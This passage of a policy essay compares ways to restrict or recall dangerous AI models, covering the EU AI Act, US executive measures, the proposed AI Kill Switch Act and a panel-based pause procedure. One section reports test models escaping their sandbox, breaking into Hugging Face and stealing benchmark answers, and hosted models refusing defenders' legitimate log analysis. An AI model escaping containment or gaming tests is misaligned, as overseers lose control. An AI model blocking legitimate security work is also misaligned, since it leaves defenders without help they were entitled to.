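The stronger criticism is that the public can't read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. Four days before the Anthropic letter, Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had criticized the executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The letter then showed developers what an official could do to a company that didn't cooperate. In late June, OpenAI limited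 the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Tech Policy Press calls the framework "voluntary in name only", which seems accurate.

### What the EU could recall

The European Union has put its emergency power in a public law, the AI Act. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and its timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

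Under the EU AI Act, a provider that publishes its model's weights under a free license can skip some of the required paperwork. It loses this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The American framework, by contrast, exempts open models however capable they are.

The Act's definition of "recall" fits open models poorly. It covers AI systems, the finished products that people build around models, and means getting the system back to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. None of these is possible for a file on a stranger's computer. In practice, a recall could mean that the developer withdraws the model, by closing its own hosted version, taking down its download pages and asking other sites to remove copies, and warns the users it can identify. The drafters seem to have known this, since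 they acknowledge in the preamble that measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. Özcan and colleagues observe that the EU's voluntary code of practice addresses the same difficulty by stressing safeguards before release and clear documentation.

The power also depends on finding a provider that would worry about a fine, such as a large company with European customers. An anonymous person who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result would not. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

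### Comparing the candidates

The table applies the seven conditions for legitimate emergency power to the candidates that have some power now.

| Condition | Developer | Hosting platform | Cloud company | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure beforehand | Sometimes, in a license | Yes, in broad terms | Yes, in broad terms | Only the underlying law | Yes |
| Narrow scope | Yes, its own model | Yes, a page or an account | Yes, one customer | No, all foreigners | Yes, one model |
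| Expiry | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reasons given | If it chooses | Not always | Often only to the customer | Few, and not in public | Yes, to the provider |
| Later review | No | Partly | Depends on the contract | Only through the courts | Yes, in EU courts |
| Remedy for those wrongly affected | No | A complaint with no deadline | Depends on the contract | None offered to customers | For the provider, not users |
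| A way to leave | Yes, keep the copy | Yes, another site | Yes, another company | Yes, another model | Yes, keep the copy |

A developer scores badly on review and remedy. Neither is much needed before release, because nobody has a right to an unpublished model, but both are needed once the model is out and other people have built on it. By then the developer has little power over the model, as Microsoft had little over WizardLM 2, and using that power means admitting a mistake.

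Hosting platforms can act on altered versions that the developer never saw. Their main weakness is that uploaders can't predict or check their decisions, and Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face would give people another reason to question the motives behind those decisions. Cloud companies usually know too little to judge a model. They can provide useful evidence, as Amazon's researchers did in June, but Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Someone without such ties should check a report like that before anybody acts on it.

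Of the candidates, only a government can bind every company in its territory, including those that don't want to lose a dangerous model's customers. Most of the June order's faults were procedural, and a legislature could correct them, but it could not extend the government's power beyond its territory. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model, many people would also see the order as trade policy, even if the model was dangerous.

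No international body has this power, though one might be more widely trusted. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models. The declaration from the February 2025 summit in Paris had 64 signatories, not including the United States or Britain, and did not address the specific problems of advanced open models. Their paper says international bodies should help assess models and set standards, and leaves enforcement to governments. That division makes sense because countries are more likely to accept scientific findings from abroad than orders from foreign officials.

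Arbitrum's Security Council answers to token holders, but an open model's users have no votes, and nobody keeps a register of them or knows how many there are. An independent body would therefore have to get its authority from a law or from terms that platforms and hosting firms publish in advance.

### When the defenders needed an open model

People who oppose any such power can cite a recent incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters it uses for the public. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software packages and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke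 in, and took them.

After Hugging Face caught the intrusion, its staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to hosted models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that blocked the requests as Claude Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The log also contained stolen credentials, which never left the company's systems.

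Fable had returned two weeks earlier with a filter that Anthropic had added to end the suspension, even though it was known to cause more false alarms. That filter may have had nothing to do with the refusals, because Fable 5 had very cautious filters from the start and Opus refused too. But if a government can switch a model off, the provider has a reason to block anything that looks suspicious, especially attack logs.

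The case against emergency power is therefore that it would miss the attacker and hit the defender. The intruder was a closed model under its own developer's control, so no rule about open weights would have stopped it. Restricting one model may also fail to contain what it can do. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to those of Claude Mythos Preview by running older open-weight models on the same code. (The firms knew that this code had something in it worth finding, which makes the search easier.)

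Sudden shutdowns can also drive users away. A writer for Lawfare argues that foreign businesses learn from them not to depend on American AI, and notes that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on the service OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The warning about dependence is reasonable, but much of that growth must have had other causes, such as low prices, because the Fable suspension came only in June 2026.

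Attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did, and they can remove its safeguards without explaining themselves to anyone. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could solve part of the problem by approving defenders before an emergency, and OpenAI did give Hugging Face special access afterward. But an approved defender would still have to send the stolen credentials to another company and rely on that company to keep the model available during the emergency.

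Reading a log is also easier than breaking into a browser. GLM-5.2 did well at reading logs, although it failed every task in Anthropic's test of whether a model can take full control of a program. The incident is therefore strong evidence that defenders need a capable model of their own, but much weaker evidence that everyone needs the most dangerous model.

### A procedure with limits

The security councils on blockchains suggest how to limit any emergency power over open models. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in Congress, offers a second approach. Members of the House introduced it two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the intrusion (U.S. Congress, 2026). CyberScoop, which published an opinion piece against the bill, names Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran as the bill's sponsors.

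The *AI Kill Switch Act* lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a model escaping its operators' control. The action must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to court.

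Lutnick could not have used this power against Fable 5, because a bypass that reveals minor flaws is not a covered incident. The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case because the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The answer would depend largely on whether that exclusion still applies after the models have escaped from the test.

A better procedure could avoid two weaknesses in the bill. Its orders have no expiry date, and a request for reconsideration is automatically denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The bill also does little about open models, because it covers only companies that offer a model as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only models whose training would cost more than $100 million in rented computing. At $3 per processor-hour, training gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $6.3 million.

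A procedure for open models would need at least these parts:

- **A named body.** A panel modeled on Arbitrum's council could include scientists from several countries' testing institutes, security researchers and people who build on open models, but nobody employed by a competing developer. The panel would decide, and platforms and hosting firms would carry out the decision, so that the people who declare an emergency are not the ones who act on it.
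- **A published trigger.** Two laboratories would have to show independently that the model, without its safeguards, can do serious harm that other available models can't. Anthropic and its partners have proposed a similar test for bypasses, which asks how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The bypass of Fable 5 would have failed it, if Anthropic's results are right.
- **Limited actions.** The panel could pause downloads from participating platforms and restrict paid access through hosting firms. It would have no power over anyone's computer or existing copy, so a defender in Hugging Face's position could carry on.
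- **Expiry.** A pause would end after 14 days unless a wider group confirmed it.
- **Appeal.** Developers and affected users could both object. If the panel didn't answer within five days, the pause would lapse, which reverses the rule in the bill.

If the panel announced a particular pause in advance, people would rush to save the models, as they did before Civitai's ban. But it could publish its rules years ahead and its reasons soon after each decision, leaving out details of unpatched flaws.

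Letting a pause on an open model expire does less harm than lifting a freeze on a blockchain, which releases all the frozen coins at once. A paused model keeps spreading through private copies, so the pause achieves less every week and there would soon be little reason to extend it.

### A model found dangerous after a week

Suppose a developer publishes a model on a Monday. By the following Monday, 50,000 people have downloaded it and 200,000 use it through hosting firms. A researcher then shows that, without its safeguards, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in a popular browser far more often than any other open model. Two laboratories confirm this by Wednesday, and the panel votes for a pause. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

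The hosting firms can act within the hour. They can block requests to attack software while still serving a clinic's translation requests, so they don't have to drop the model. The platforms stop new downloads and block exact copies of the file, but the 50,000 existing copies keep working.

Suppose also that 20 criminal groups want the model, eight already have it, and six of the other twelve find it elsewhere, so that 14 groups have it instead of 20. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster falls from about 88% to 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. That reduction is worthwhile, but too small to count as control.

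The pause is more useful for the time it gives defenders. The browser's maker can use its own copy to search for flaws while some attackers are still looking for a copy, and can release fixes before the 14 days end. Two weeks would make little difference against a danger that nobody can patch, such as a biological weapon.

If the laboratories are wrong, the developer loses at most two weeks of downloads unless the wider group repeats the mistake. A download site in a country that doesn't take part could undo much of the pause in an afternoon. The panel could show the site's operators the evidence and ask them to cooperate, but they might reasonably want to know why a group they never agreed to should decide what they publish.

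If the developer had started with a hosted service, it could have switched the model off for all 250,000 users on the day the researcher called.
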